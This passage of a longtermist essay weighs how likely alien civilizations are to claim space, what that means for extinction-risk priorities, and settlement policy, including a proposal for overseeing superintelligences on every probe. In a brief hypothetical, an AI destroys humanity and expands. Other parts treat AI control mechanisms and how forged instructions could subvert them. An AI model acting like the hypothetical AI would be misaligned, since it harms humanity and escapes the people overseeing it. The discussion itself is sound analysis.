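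Riché also gives a more conservative figure of 64 per cent, based on Finnveden's model. Finnveden's own summary puts it at around 70 per cent. This share applies only to the galaxies still unclaimed when Earth's descendants arrive, which Finnveden expects to be 50 of every 1,000 they could reach. If Earth's descendants did not settle those 50, others would eventually settle about 35 of them and 15 would stay empty.

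Both estimates depend on which possible universes count most in the decision. Under causal decision theory, people consider only what their choice causes. Under evidential decision theory, they treat the choice as evidence about what others who reason the same way will choose, and count those results too. Riché uses a weak version of evidential decision theory, in which people's choices are evidence only about their exact copies, meaning beings in an identical state in distant parts of a very large universe.

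An example shows why copies of our civilization matter so much. Suppose two universes are equally likely. In the sparse one, our civilization has no copies and could take 100 galaxies that nobody else would use. In the crowded one, there are 50 versions of it, too far apart to compete with one another. Each version could take only 10 galaxies, and other civilizations would use 9 of those if it didn't.

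| What the planner counts | Galaxies at stake, sparse universe | Galaxies at stake, crowded universe | Average claimed-anyway share |
|---|---|---|---|
| One civilization | 100 | 10 | 8% |
| All versions of it | 100 | 500 | 75% |

A planner who counts only one civilization should mostly plan for a sparse universe, where there is more to gain, while one who counts all versions of it should plan for a crowded universe. For the first planner, Riché estimates that the share of space other civilizations would claim if Earth's did not is below 50 per cent using Cook's results and below 1 per cent using Finnveden's.

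Riché presents this as a disagreement about decision theory, but the self-indication assumption has the same effect as evidential reasoning. A causal planner who accepts the assumption will think the crowded universe 50 times as likely as the sparse one, which again gives an average share of 75 per cent. The low figures therefore apply only to people who reject both evidential reasoning and the self-indication assumption.

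Riché suggests that people who are unsure between the two decision theories should mostly follow the evidential one, because far more is at stake under it if they have many copies. He concedes that this argument is not fully rigorous. It requires a common scale for comparing the stakes under each theory, and without one, people could justify following any theory by assigning it large enough stakes. Exact copies might also not exist. Riché expects them in an infinite universe, or in a very large one where matter can be arranged in only a limited number of ways.

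### What could raise or lower the share

Humanity's extinction might only delay expansion from Earth, because another intelligent species could evolve and expand into space before the planet becomes uninhabitable. This would raise the share of space that would be claimed without humanity, even in a universe with no aliens.

Resources may run down before anyone else arrives, which would lower the share. Riché guesses that others could reach the same space up to 40 billion years later than Earth's descendants, by which time many of today's Sun-like stars will have burned out. But hydrogen not yet in stars would last longer, and another species from Earth might arrive much sooner. Allowing for all this, Riché estimates an average loss of 6 per cent, which lowers the share from 84 to 79 per cent. The calculation is little more than guesses, but the loss would have to be several times larger to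 change the conclusion.

Riché also argues that the share should be higher if people's choices are evidence about many other civilizations, not only exact copies. But this correlation could also lower the share. Suppose two neighbouring civilizations could each fill the space that Earth's descendants would have taken, and each has a 60 per cent chance of surviving long enough to do so. The chance that at least one does is 84 per cent. If humanity puts less effort into its own survival because it expects others to fill the space, and that is evidence that the neighbours are doing the same, their chances might fall to 50 per cent each. The share would then drop to 75 per cent. Exact copies don't cause this problem, because they are too far away to be the neighbours who take the space.

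A reader commenting on Buhler's 2023 post *The (short) case for predicting what Aliens value* suggested that, to avoid this trap, any civilization that sees no others could act as if it were the first, so that the one that really is first takes proper care. Buhler thought the idea had merit but doubted that everyone should follow it, given the possible harm from conflict between civilizations.

### MacAskill's challenge to Ord

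Ord's 2023 essay *Shaping humanity's longterm trajectory* describes a curve showing how much value humanity produces at each moment. The area under the curve is the value of the whole future, and the value of changing that future is the area between the old curve and the new one. Ord uses this to compare reducing existential risk with other ways to improve the future, such as speeding up progress or improving the values that guide humanity.

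The philosopher William MacAskill replied that this leaves out what would happen without humanity. He thought someone could reasonably give a 90 per cent chance that another technologically capable species would evolve on Earth if humans died out. The same person could also give a 90 per cent chance that aliens would settle the star systems humans would have settled, and expect them to do about as much good. If these chances are independent and the new species would always expand, there is a 99 per cent chance that another civilization would claim the resources anyway. Preventing extinction would then mostly change how the resources are used and have little effect on whether anyone uses them.

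MacAskill also questioned whether the curve suits a civilization that gathers resources first and uses them much later. If the stock of resources is fixed, permanently speeding up progress uses it up sooner and leaves the total value unchanged. Speed would add value only if it secured resources that would otherwise go unused or be used worse by someone else.

Ord answered that he had left aliens out partly because he thinks we are probably alone. He also thought that several civilizations could interact in many ways and that no model was clearly the best, though some possibilities were likely and simple enough to be worth analysing. His first reason supports a low estimate of the share of space that aliens would claim if we didn't, but neither reason is evidence about whether alien civilizations would do as much good as humanity's.

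### Whether others would use the space well

*Longtermist implications of aliens Space-Faring Civilizations*, the first post in Riché's series, collects what earlier writers have said about this question. Much of their disagreement is about whether some moral truths hold for everyone, as moral realists think. If advanced civilizations tend to discover these truths and act on them, aliens might use a galaxy about as well as humans would. Discovering them is not enough, because a civilization could work out what is good without caring about it.

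Moral anti-realists think there are no moral truths, so people can judge the future only by their own values. Finnveden points out that humans are more likely than aliens to share those values, but he is unsure how strong this argument is because he thinks goals might converge to some extent. Jan Brauner and Friederike Grosse-Holz argued in 2018 that the values people would hold after careful reflection probably depend on human culture or the structure of the human brain. They therefore prefer that humanity's descendants get the space, although they admit they can only guess whether aliens would be more or less compassionate.

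The preference for settlers from Earth over aliens is weaker than it sounds, because the beings who settle distant galaxies might share little with people alive today. They might be machines, or descendants changed by millions of years of history. Their human ancestry is a reason to favour them only if human values survive that long.

Brian Tomasik, who writes about reducing suffering, thinks humans are plausibly more compassionate than a random alien civilization. He suggests that if other animals had taken humans' place, bonobos might have built a kinder civilization, but chimpanzees or killer whales a crueller one. Part of his argument is that humans value compassion highly, while a random species probably values something else more. This is a good reason for people who care about compassion to prefer humans, but aliens could use the same argument to show that humans fall short on whatever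 the aliens value most.

A species may need to cooperate well before it can travel between stars. Simon Knutsson suggested to Tomasik that any species able to settle space would therefore have to be more peaceful than humans have been. Tomasik replied that a species could also stop its members from fighting each other through authoritarian rule, or through strong loyalty to a group that cares nothing for outsiders. Human history supports his reply, since countries can organize their citizens very well to conquer other people.

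In 2021, Anthony DiGiovanni considered whether aliens would care impartially about others. Such concern should be common if it grows out of cooperation and rational reflection, but could be rare if it depends on particular cultures, as Joseph Henrich's work suggests. Even then, the economic conditions that produce those cultures might also occur elsewhere. DiGiovanni sees mixed evidence in human history. People have extended moral concern from their tribes to other humans and, in part, to animals. They have also committed genocide, greatly expanded factory farming, and been unusually prone to planned aggression for primates.

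Having values close to human ones could also make a civilization worse. Tomasik worries that minds modelled on humans would be more capable of what we recognize as suffering. An enemy that understood what humans care about could threaten it. A civilization with completely alien goals might create little that humans would call good or terrible. DiGiovanni doubts that this difference is large, because he thinks suffering is simpler to produce than the things people value.

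Some alien civilizations might not be conscious. If only one in three were, and those did as much good as Earth's descendants, the average value of alien expansion would be a third of ours. If aliens would otherwise claim 84 per cent of the space Earth's descendants take, our descendants would then add 72 per cent of the value they appear to create, compared with 16 per cent if alien expansion were as valuable as ours.

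### Riché's case for similar value

Riché argues in *The Convergent Path to the Stars* that we should start by assuming that humanity is typical. Nobody can predict what a civilization will do with its galaxies from what its ancestors were like. An impartial person, who does not favour human values just because they are human, would therefore need evidence that humans are very unusual before expecting them to do much better or worse than other civilizations.

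Riché also thinks that competition narrows the kinds of beings that shape expanding civilizations. The kind of life that produces such civilizations fastest will take most of the space, and that life is probably based on carbon and water. It will need planets where conditions stay stable for billions of years. The species that succeeds will probably live on land, hunt, and be good at learning from others. Competition between regions, countries and companies then decides who controls the technology. On Earth, between 10 and 10,000 people might have the most influence over the result.

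This argument is better for predicting what such beings can do than what they want. Almost any successful civilization would need science, industry and some way of organizing large groups, but a society could have all of these whether it cared about all conscious beings or only about its rulers. Riché's account of the later stages also relies on the history of one planet. He does not claim that aliens would have human values, and the post does not review the arguments against similarity.

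The appeal to ignorance is harder to dismiss, but it works only for someone who is impartial in Riché's sense. It also covers only how well each civilization would do on average, not how much we can influence it. People alive today may be able to change what humanity's descendants value, but they can't do the same for a civilization a billion light years away. Even if both would do equally well on average, we could still gain a great deal by improving the one we can affect.

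Buhler thinks the values of expanding aliens should be no harder to study than the rate at which they spread, and that research on evolution already offers useful clues. A reader objected that any superintelligence descended from humanity would be better at this research. That is a good reason to leave the details for later, but people deciding today how much effort to put into preventing extinction still need a rough answer.

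Someone unsure how much good aliens would do can average over the possibilities. Suppose they give a 40 per cent chance that aliens would do as much good as Earth's descendants, 30 per cent that they would do half as much, 20 per cent that they would produce nothing of value, and 10 per cent that they would do as much harm as Earth's descendants would do good. On average, aliens would then do 0.45 times as much good as Earth's descendants, and Earth's descendants would add 62 per cent of the value they appear to create. These chances should reflect who would take the most territory, because the civilizations that expand fastest may not be typical.

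### How each view changes policy

If aliens would do about as well as Earth's descendants, improving what expands from Earth matters more than ensuring that something does. Suppose Earth's descendants have an 80 per cent chance of expanding and, if they do, a 50 per cent chance of a good result. A good result is worth 1 per unit of space and a bad one 0, so they would average 0.5 per unit, and aliens would average the same. In an empty universe, raising the chance of a good result by one percentage point is worth 1.6 times as much as raising the chance of expansion by one point. If aliens would claim 84 per cent of the space anyway, it is worth ten times as much.

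Riché therefore suggests giving less priority to preventing extinction from nuclear or biological weapons when the aim is to improve the distant future. Protecting people alive now would still be a reason to prevent it. DiGiovanni reaches a similar conclusion from uncertainty alone, because he thinks the comparison with aliens is too speculative to show whether preventing extinction is good or bad in the long run. Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk* argues on broader grounds that many other ways of improving the far future are comparable in value to reducing existential risk.

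The shift towards quality depends on why aliens would do as well as us. If nobody can tell who would do better, there may be plenty of room to improve what humanity's descendants value. But if all advanced civilizations end up with the same values whatever their ancestors do, trying to improve them on Earth would also achieve little.

The kind of catastrophe that happens on Earth also matters. A pandemic that killed everyone would leave the space open to other civilizations, while an AI that destroyed humanity and then expanded would keep them out. If the AI produced nothing of value and aliens would have done as well as Earth's descendants, the AI catastrophe would be about six times as bad as the pandemic. Riché therefore proposes work on a fallback in case attempts to give AI good goals fail. One option is to train early AI systems to actively prefer not to settle space, and to remove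 that preference later if they turn out to have good goals and accept correction.

For the same reason, finding out that life is common would not automatically justify bigger gambles. Maxwell Tabarrok argued in 2022 that people who care about all conscious beings should then worry less about extinction and accept riskier paths that might lead to a better future. This makes sense only if a failed gamble leaves the space open to other civilizations, and some of the worst failures would fill it instead.

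If aliens would produce nothing of value, their presence gives no reason to care less about whether Earth's descendants expand. If they would fill galaxies with suffering, the case for claiming space is stronger than in an empty universe. In the table's worst case, even a worthless civilization from Earth would be better than none, because it would keep the space from something worse. But this would only double the tiny loss from a century's delay, so it is still a much better reason to develop faster probes than to launch early.

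Conflict could change the result even if both sides had good values. Suppose Earth's descendants could take 100 galaxies, 84 of which aliens would otherwise take and use just as well. Expanding then adds the value of the other 16. If it also adds a 10 per cent chance of a war that destroys the value of 200 galaxies across both sides, the expected loss is 20 galaxies, and it would be better not to expand. If aliens would do only half as well, expanding adds the value of 58 galaxies (16 plus half of 84), which is more than the expected loss from war even if every lost galaxy counted in full.

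Staying at home would not prevent a meeting with another expanding civilization, so the danger of war is a reason against expansion only if a larger territory makes war more likely or more destructive. Buhler points out that a meeting might also lead to cooperation, with each side giving some weight to what the other values. The gains from cooperation could make a meeting worthwhile even if neither side would use the disputed galaxies better than the other.

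## Whether rivals favour a ban, tighter control or neither

A singleton on Earth might ban settlement of distant space, even if other civilizations would then take it. In *The Coming Cosmic Control Conflict*, Hanson (2021) expects the main political divide of the future to be between authorities who enforce such a ban and rebels who try to evade it.

1. Human organizations have kept growing in size and reach, so a strong world government is likely within a few centuries.
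2. That government will manage problems that people blame on competition, such as overpopulation and drifting values. Artificial life will make these problems more pressing because it can evolve much faster than biological life.
3. Independent colonies could undo this work by letting their populations explode or their values change, and could then outcompete the industries at home. They would also lower the status of whoever runs the central government.
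4. The government could not control colonies closely. Distant settlers could not wait for its approval, and including them as equals would slow every decision. A single colony that broke away and kept expanding could cancel out success everywhere else.
5. The government will therefore be tempted to forbid settlement beyond some manageable distance. This would put its civilization at a great disadvantage if it ever met one that had expanded.

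The first step extends a trend that could stop, but the rest of the argument applies to any singleton, however it forms.

A ban fails if rebels evade it even once, so the longer it must last, the lower its yearly risk of failure must be. For a 90 per cent chance of lasting a thousand years, that risk can be about 1 in 10,000. For a billion years, it must be about 1 in 10 billion. If the ban lets people settle 1,000 nearby systems, any of which could launch a probe, the risk from each must be a thousand times lower still. A reader of Hanson's post pointed out that thousands of people a year had escaped from North Korea despite its extreme restrictions on emigration.

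The government could send a faster probe after an escaped one, but nobody can catch a probe that already travels at the practical speed limit, so better technology favours the rebels.

### Whether a distant meeting would influence policy

Hanson thinks a meeting with aliens perhaps a billion years away may matter little to a government compared with its immediate concerns, and that officials might find it easier to stress the lack of proof that expanding aliens exist. As a prediction about politics, this is convincing. A government that discounted the future by only 0.1 per cent a year would give a loss 20,000 years away about two billionths of the weight of the same loss today. Even a government that did not discount the future could doubt that its decisions would still matter by the time of the meeting. If it had a one-in-a-million chance of collapsing each year, it would have practically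 no chance of lasting that long.

If rivals are a billion light years away and approach at nearly light speed, delaying expansion by another century loses almost nothing, so the government can deal with nearer problems first. But every later generation could make the same calculation and decide to wait another century. After 500 million years of such decisions, the government would have lost seven-eighths of the territory it could have reached before its rivals. A pause avoids this only if it includes a date or a condition for ending it.

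Waiting until astronomers see a rival would reduce Earth's safety less than the territory it could claim. Even a civilization that started a billion light years away and expanded at 99 per cent of light speed would be visible about 10 million years before it arrived. That is long enough to spread through the Milky Way, since a ship at a tenth of light speed could cross the disc in about a million years. But the frontier would be so close behind its own light that Earth's descendants could claim little in that direction.

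The danger of a ban on expansion depends on how far it still lets people settle. Keeping everyone on one planet would leave them exposed to a single attack, while allowing scattered habitats around the Sun and nearby stars would remove much of that danger. A ban also sacrifices less value if rivals would use the space about as well as Earth's descendants would.

### Four policies in four kinds of universe

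A government could ban long-range settlement, pause it for a limited time, let people expand under common rules, or leave every group free to take what it can. The table compares these policies.

| Policy | No rivals | Distant expanding rivals | An older quiet power already here | Hostile hidden civilizations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permanent ban | Leaves almost everything within reach empty | Lets rivals take the space and surround Earth | Loses little if the older power forbids expansion anyway | Keeps people in a few places that an enemy could hit |
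| Temporary pause | Loses about one part in 5 billion a year | Loses about one part in 330 million a year | Gives time to look for the power before provoking it | Safe only if people disperse near home meanwhile |
| Expansion under common rules | Can prevent a wasteful race | Can prevent the race and set one policy for borders | Can keep every group within the power's limits | Disperses people and may keep those near home quiet |
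| Free-for-all | Risks waste and mistakes that nobody can reverse | Gains almost nothing by starting earlier | Lets one group provoke a response against everyone | Disperses people quickly but lets any group reveal them |

A permanent ban is the best policy only if someone else would enforce one anyway. Hanson reasons that if some UFOs are alien craft, their makers probably banned expansion at home millions of years ago and have come here to enforce the ban on us. They would have to travel here to enforce it, so in a military sense they would have expanded themselves. *From AI to distant probes* (Vinding 2024) instead imagines almost invisible probes that study civilizations approaching the technological level of the probes' makers, partly to keep control of those civilizations.

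Nobody on Earth can tell whether such a power exists, but a planner could guard against it without a permanent ban. During a pause, the government could test for interference by sending a few slow probes, unable to copy themselves, to nearby stars. This would carry much less risk of provocation than a wave of settlers. If nothing happens, the government can still expand, though the power might ignore harmless probes and act only against real settlers.

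Competition among groups on Earth is a stronger reason to delay space settlement than aliens are. Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* suggests delaying widespread settlement and restricting resource grabs beyond Earth. Whoever exploited space first might gain a billion times as much energy as Earth receives from the Sun, and could outgrow everyone else without fighting. Decisions about who owns resources outside the solar system might also last a very long time, and a delay would keep them open.

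A pause could end in stages. The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a scenario that recommends delaying superintelligence until 2040, has a supplement on governing space. According to the LessWrong post *Contra AI 2040 on permanent inequality*, the supplement tentatively suggests distributing 10 per cent of space resources now, 10 per cent in a century, 10 per cent in a millennium, and so on. The supplement raises the concern that people who expect bargaining power to decide their shares would compete for position instead of cooperating to reduce the risks of AI.

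Possible rivals limit how long the later stages can be delayed. If each date were ten times as far away as the one before, the ninth share would come after a billion years and the tenth after 10 billion. If unallocated space stayed empty, fast rivals a billion light years away would have taken both shares by then.

*Contra AI 2040 on permanent inequality* proposes dividing space by distance instead. Earth would allocate everything within 1,000 light years now and use some future competition or civic process to assign each further shell of 1,000 light years. If settlers kept moving outward at 99 per cent of light speed, Earth would have to allocate a new shell about every ten years for its message to reach it before they did. It would be easier to give the settlers a rule for dividing space before they left.

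### What a central authority could add

Rivals add little to the case for a central authority that pools resources to launch probes, because reaching other galaxies takes only a small fraction of the solar system's resources. Armstrong and Sandberg estimate that even a group with 1 per cent of the Sun's output could launch probes at the whole reachable universe in 25 days. Pooling resources would help more with developing better probes, which needs research and testing as well as energy.

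Preventing an internal race is a better reason for central authority. Settlers from Earth racing each other could burn the cosmic commons whether or not aliens exist, leaving fewer resources to defend a border. Internal wars might also be harder to deter than wars with aliens because, in Millidge's view, attack and defence are more evenly matched within a galaxy than between galaxies. A government that kept the peace among its own settlers would therefore strengthen its civilization against aliens, even if it never sent a fleet to the border.

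A civilization with a large territory probably could not send help across it in time, because news and ships would take too long to travel. Help could arrive within a few million years from galaxies a million light years from the fighting. A common defence would therefore have to rely on local alliances and on reserves that settlers built in advance. If a single galaxy can defend itself with few resources, even these alliances may add little.

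A single negotiating party would prevent contradictory promises and could stop one group from starting a war that others had to fight. Settlers could get most of this benefit by following a border policy fixed before they left, but if that policy were wrong, they would all make the same mistake. Using different policies on different borders would show which ones worked, although news of a success might arrive too late to help elsewhere.

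Rivals also reduce what control over Earth's settlers can achieve, because a singleton can prevent its own people from causing a catastrophe but has no comparable power over civilizations it does not govern. Suppose technology makes it possible to trigger vacuum decay, and each civilization that could destroy the region has a 10 per cent chance of doing so. If Earth's civilization is the only one, perfect control over its descendants lowers the danger from 10 per cent to zero. If there are ten such civilizations, including Earth's, it lowers the danger only from 65 to 61 per cent.

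### A nightwatchman on every probe

Forethought's *A nightwatchman on every probe* (August 2026) proposes a form of central control that does not depend on messages from the centre. The name comes from the philosopher Robert Nozick's "nightwatchman state", which only enforces contracts, protects property and defends its people. Forethought cites Kevin Kohler's observation that past empires held together with communication delays of up to about three months. Light travels a quarter of a light year in that time, so by this standard an empire ruled from Earth could not include even the nearest star.

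The *AI 2040* supplement suggests in one sentence that every probe sent to colonize another star system could carry a superintelligence to stop the colony from seizing others' resources. Forethought's proposal develops this idea into a system.

1. Every probe that leaves the solar system carries a nightwatchman, and no colony may launch another probe without a copy.
2. The nightwatchman remains stronger than anyone else in the colony. To do this, it may have to monitor industry and the creation of new superintelligences, which must either share its purpose or be unable to interfere with it.
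3. It enforces a universal code, which protects property and forbids destroying the universe or creating suffering on an astronomical scale. It also blocks launches that break any rules against wasteful racing.
4. It may enforce contracts between star systems if the parties ask it to, and may collect taxes for public goods.
5. It accepts changes to its policy from legitimate authorities, for example after a vote.

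Apart from these limits, settlers could govern themselves as they wished. The founders might also delay expansion until they had finalised the code and technology had advanced almost as far as it could, so that the nightwatchmen knew which dangers to prevent. Forethought thinks it would be reckless to launch probes first and nightwatchmen later, because the first settlers might outrun or overpower them.

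Forethought's list of possible public goods includes defence against aliens, research, and resources set aside for impartial moral purposes. A public good benefits people whether or not they pay for it. If an invention costs 100 units and saves each of 1,000 galaxies one unit, the galaxies together save more than it costs, but none would pay for it alone. A tax could solve this problem.

Defence plans, warnings and research results travel at light speed and can benefit many galaxies, but weapons or fuel sent from the interior might reach the border hundreds of millions of years too late. So a rule requiring each galaxy to keep its own reserves would often work better than a tax that moved resources between galaxies.

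Nightwatchmen could help keep the peace with rivals if the property they protected included the rivals' galaxies. No faction could then cross a border that the civilization had agreed to respect. Rivals would still have to believe that every probe carried a nightwatchman and that its code protected their galaxies. If the code protected only property held by Earth's descendants, it could keep the peace among them but still let a colony start a war with a rival.

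Forethought acknowledges that the proposal would lock in a system that might be wrong. A code that forbids too much could stop moral and social progress, while one that forbids too little, or is too easy to change, would let dangerous groups get around it. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum post *A nightwatchman on every probe* suggested testing institutions inside the solar system first. Everyone's resources would grow tenfold at a time, with a review after each step, and it would take about seven more steps for people to reach their full share of the Sun's output. If eight steps took a century each, and rivals were a billion light years away, the delay would lose only about two millionths of the territory.

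Identical nightwatchmen would also share any flaw. Suppose each design has a 1 per cent chance of containing a serious flaw. If every colony uses the same design, there is a 1 per cent chance that they are all flawed. If colonies use ten independent designs, the chance that all ten are flawed is negligible, but the chance that at least one is flawed rises to almost 10 per cent. Using several designs is therefore safer if a rogue colony would do only local damage, but not if it could destroy everything.

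Rivals strengthen the case for using several nightwatchman designs. An enemy that captured one border galaxy could study its nightwatchman and use any weakness it found against every copy. It might also try to forge instructions to change policy, since nightwatchmen accept instructions from outside. But if vacuum decay is possible, adding designs increases the chance that a flaw lets someone trigger it. Forethought cites Damon Binder's estimate of about a 25 per cent chance that a technologically mature civilization could trigger it deliberately, which is high enough to make the choice difficult.

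The nightwatchmen would need to watch for superweapons, unauthorized launches and attempts to disable them, possibly by monitoring every large industrial facility. Forethought accepts that some people would find this incompatible with freedom or privacy. It suggests that nightwatchmen could switch themselves off once cosmic expansion had isolated the galaxies from one another, although nobody would then be there to prevent extreme suffering. That isolation is about 150 billion years away. It would also protect a group of galaxies from rivals elsewhere, but not from rivals already settled within the group.

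Forethought says it would probably oppose the plan without strong guarantees that nightwatchmen would enforce only the narrow code. It does not think any present government should have this power, but expects that people will eventually be able to build AI systems with provable limits. A proof would help only if it covered the whole system, including who may change the code and how a nightwatchman decides whether someone has broken it. The offences are also hard to define. A comment on the announcement of *AI 2040* quotes the supplement as saying that superintelligent AI might have to work out the exact boundaries of torture and slavery.

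### Selection for expansionist values

Controlling settlers might protect what a civilization values from competition at home but leave the civilization weaker against aliens. Buhler (2023) argues in *The Grabby Values Selection Thesis* that some values favour expansion more than others, so the largest civilizations should tend to hold those that favour it more. For example, people who value spreading for its own sake will probably claim more space than people who dislike polluting it.

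This selection can happen within a civilization, as its most expansionist groups gain more resources, or between civilizations, as the most expansionist ones gain more territory. Buhler thinks selection within a civilization matters much more, because many more groups can compete there, unless the civilization fixes its values early. Advanced AI might make this internal selection especially fast and strong.

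Suppose careful settlers stop for an extra century in each galaxy to consider the consequences of continuing, and reach a border 500 million light years away in 500 hops. They arrive 50,000 years later than they could have. A less careful group from Earth, travelling at the same speed, could take every galaxy ahead of them. If all the settlers from Earth were careful, though, the delay would lose them only about 0.015 per cent of their territory to aliens who started a billion light years away.

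Common rules can therefore protect caution without giving up much territory to aliens, contrary to the usual worry that any restraint on Earth means defeat by outsiders. But the rules would have to keep probes fast, since travelling 1 per cent slower than the rivals would lose about 1.5 per cent of the territory.

Buhler also considers the reply that patient agents can expand first and pursue their other values later, which would weaken both kinds of selection. In 2012, Carl Shulman compared "Locusts", who want only to expand, with "Eudaimonians", who want to create as many rich and happy lives as possible. He argued that the Eudaimonians should expand almost as eagerly, because more resources would later let them create more happy lives. Buhler finds the argument thought-provoking but quite open to challenge.

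Expanding first works best for goals that can wait. A civilization that wants to build beautiful cities can claim galaxies now and build the cities in a billion years. One that refuses to cause suffering has to obey that rule during the expansion too. A comment on Buhler's post gives the example of a technology that civilizations need to compete but can't develop without creating suffering. Those that refused to develop it would fall behind, however patient they were. If they could reach the same level of technology another way, they might lose little.

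Readers disagreed about how strong the effect would be. One thought selection would be extremely weak between civilizations and fairly weak within them. Another suggested that if everyone could travel at nearly light speed using few resources, slightly expansionist civilizations would spread about as fast as extremely expansionist ones. This fits Olson's expectation that mature civilizations will reach similar speeds, and it would mean that values had little effect on where borders formed.

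Joe Carlsmith discusses the broader problem in a 2025 talk, "Can goodness compete?". He distinguishes races that leave everyone worse off from competition in which good values have an inherent disadvantage. Coordination can stop the races because every participant would prefer to stop, but it does not solve the other problem if a competitor likes the outcome that others want to prevent. His main example is an agent with locust-like values, which wants only to grow and consume resources and might burn a galaxy to reach the next one 1 per cent faster.

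Such an agent breaks what Carlsmith calls the strategy-stealing assumption, the idea that agents with good values can copy whatever strategy their competitors use. Someone who wants to fill a galaxy with happy people can build the same ships as someone who wants to fill it with paperclips, but can't burn the galaxy for a small gain in speed without defeating the purpose of the trip. Moral rules against lying or cruelty could also be a handicap, as could the time careful agents spend reflecting.

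Carlsmith concludes that the best futures probably require a good deal of control over competition, at least where locust-like values are involved. This frightens him because such control could produce a totalitarian or stagnant world and stop people from learning. He also questions whether a world of unrestrained competition would be as empty as it sounds. Locusts would need intelligence to build spaceships, and if intelligent agents are generally conscious, a locust world would contain conscious beings. It might still contain war, great suffering or little that anyone would call good.

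In answer to a question, Carlsmith said that a civilization that limited competition at home would lose to fully developed power-maximizing aliens if it met them, or get drawn into wasteful arms races. He did not think such a meeting was likely, because he found it simpler to suppose that life is extremely rare than to accept the reasoning behind the grabby aliens model.

He concedes too much if defence is dominant. An alien civilization that burned whole galaxies to go 1 per cent faster would take only about 1.5 per cent of Earth's territory before the two met, and could not easily take the rest. A reader of Carlsmith's talk put the chance of defence dominance at about 80 per cent, and so expected unchecked locusts to destroy perhaps 20 per cent of the future's value. In the remaining cases, Earth's settlers would need weapons to match their rivals' even though they limited competition among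 themselves. Those weapons would take a lot of resources, but a government can let its people defend their galaxies while still banning aggressive colonies.

### A remote enemy as a justification for power

A government can also use the possibility of hostile aliens to justify power it wants for other reasons. States have often cited foreign enemies when restricting freedoms at home, and Forethought warns that surveillance technology built to stop terrorists could also detect political dissidents. An enemy a billion light years away would be an even better pretext, because nobody could visit it, negotiate with it or show that it did not exist.

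Officials could distort the danger in either direction. In Hanson's account, those who want to ban expansion have a reason to deny that rivals exist. Those who want larger fleets, faster development or permanent emergency powers have a reason to exaggerate the threat. Naudé sincerely argues for accelerating AI as a precaution against aliens, but a company or government could repeat the argument to avoid regulation. Decades might pass without any evidence that either side was wrong.

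A meeting with alien rivals is probably a long way off, so if they are the only reason for a measure, people can usually debate it for another century at almost no loss. A hidden enemy that might strike tomorrow is a better argument for urgency, but that is also the threat officials could most easily invent. People can support measures that protect against other disasters, such as building settlements away from Earth, without believing the story about aliens.

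Even an effective central power might do more harm than good. Suppose permanent control let Earth's descendants hold 5 per cent more territory, but carried a 10 per cent chance of a tyranny that destroyed half the value of everything they held. The expected value would be 1.05 × 0.95, or 99.75 per cent of the value without control. If rivals would have used the extra territory equally well, gaining it would add nothing, and the expected loss would be the full 5 per cent.

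A government could prepare for distant rivals with much narrower powers. It could require long-range settlers to follow an agreed border policy, keep reserves in each galaxy and share what they learned about defence. None of this would require it to monitor people's opinions or decide how they lived.
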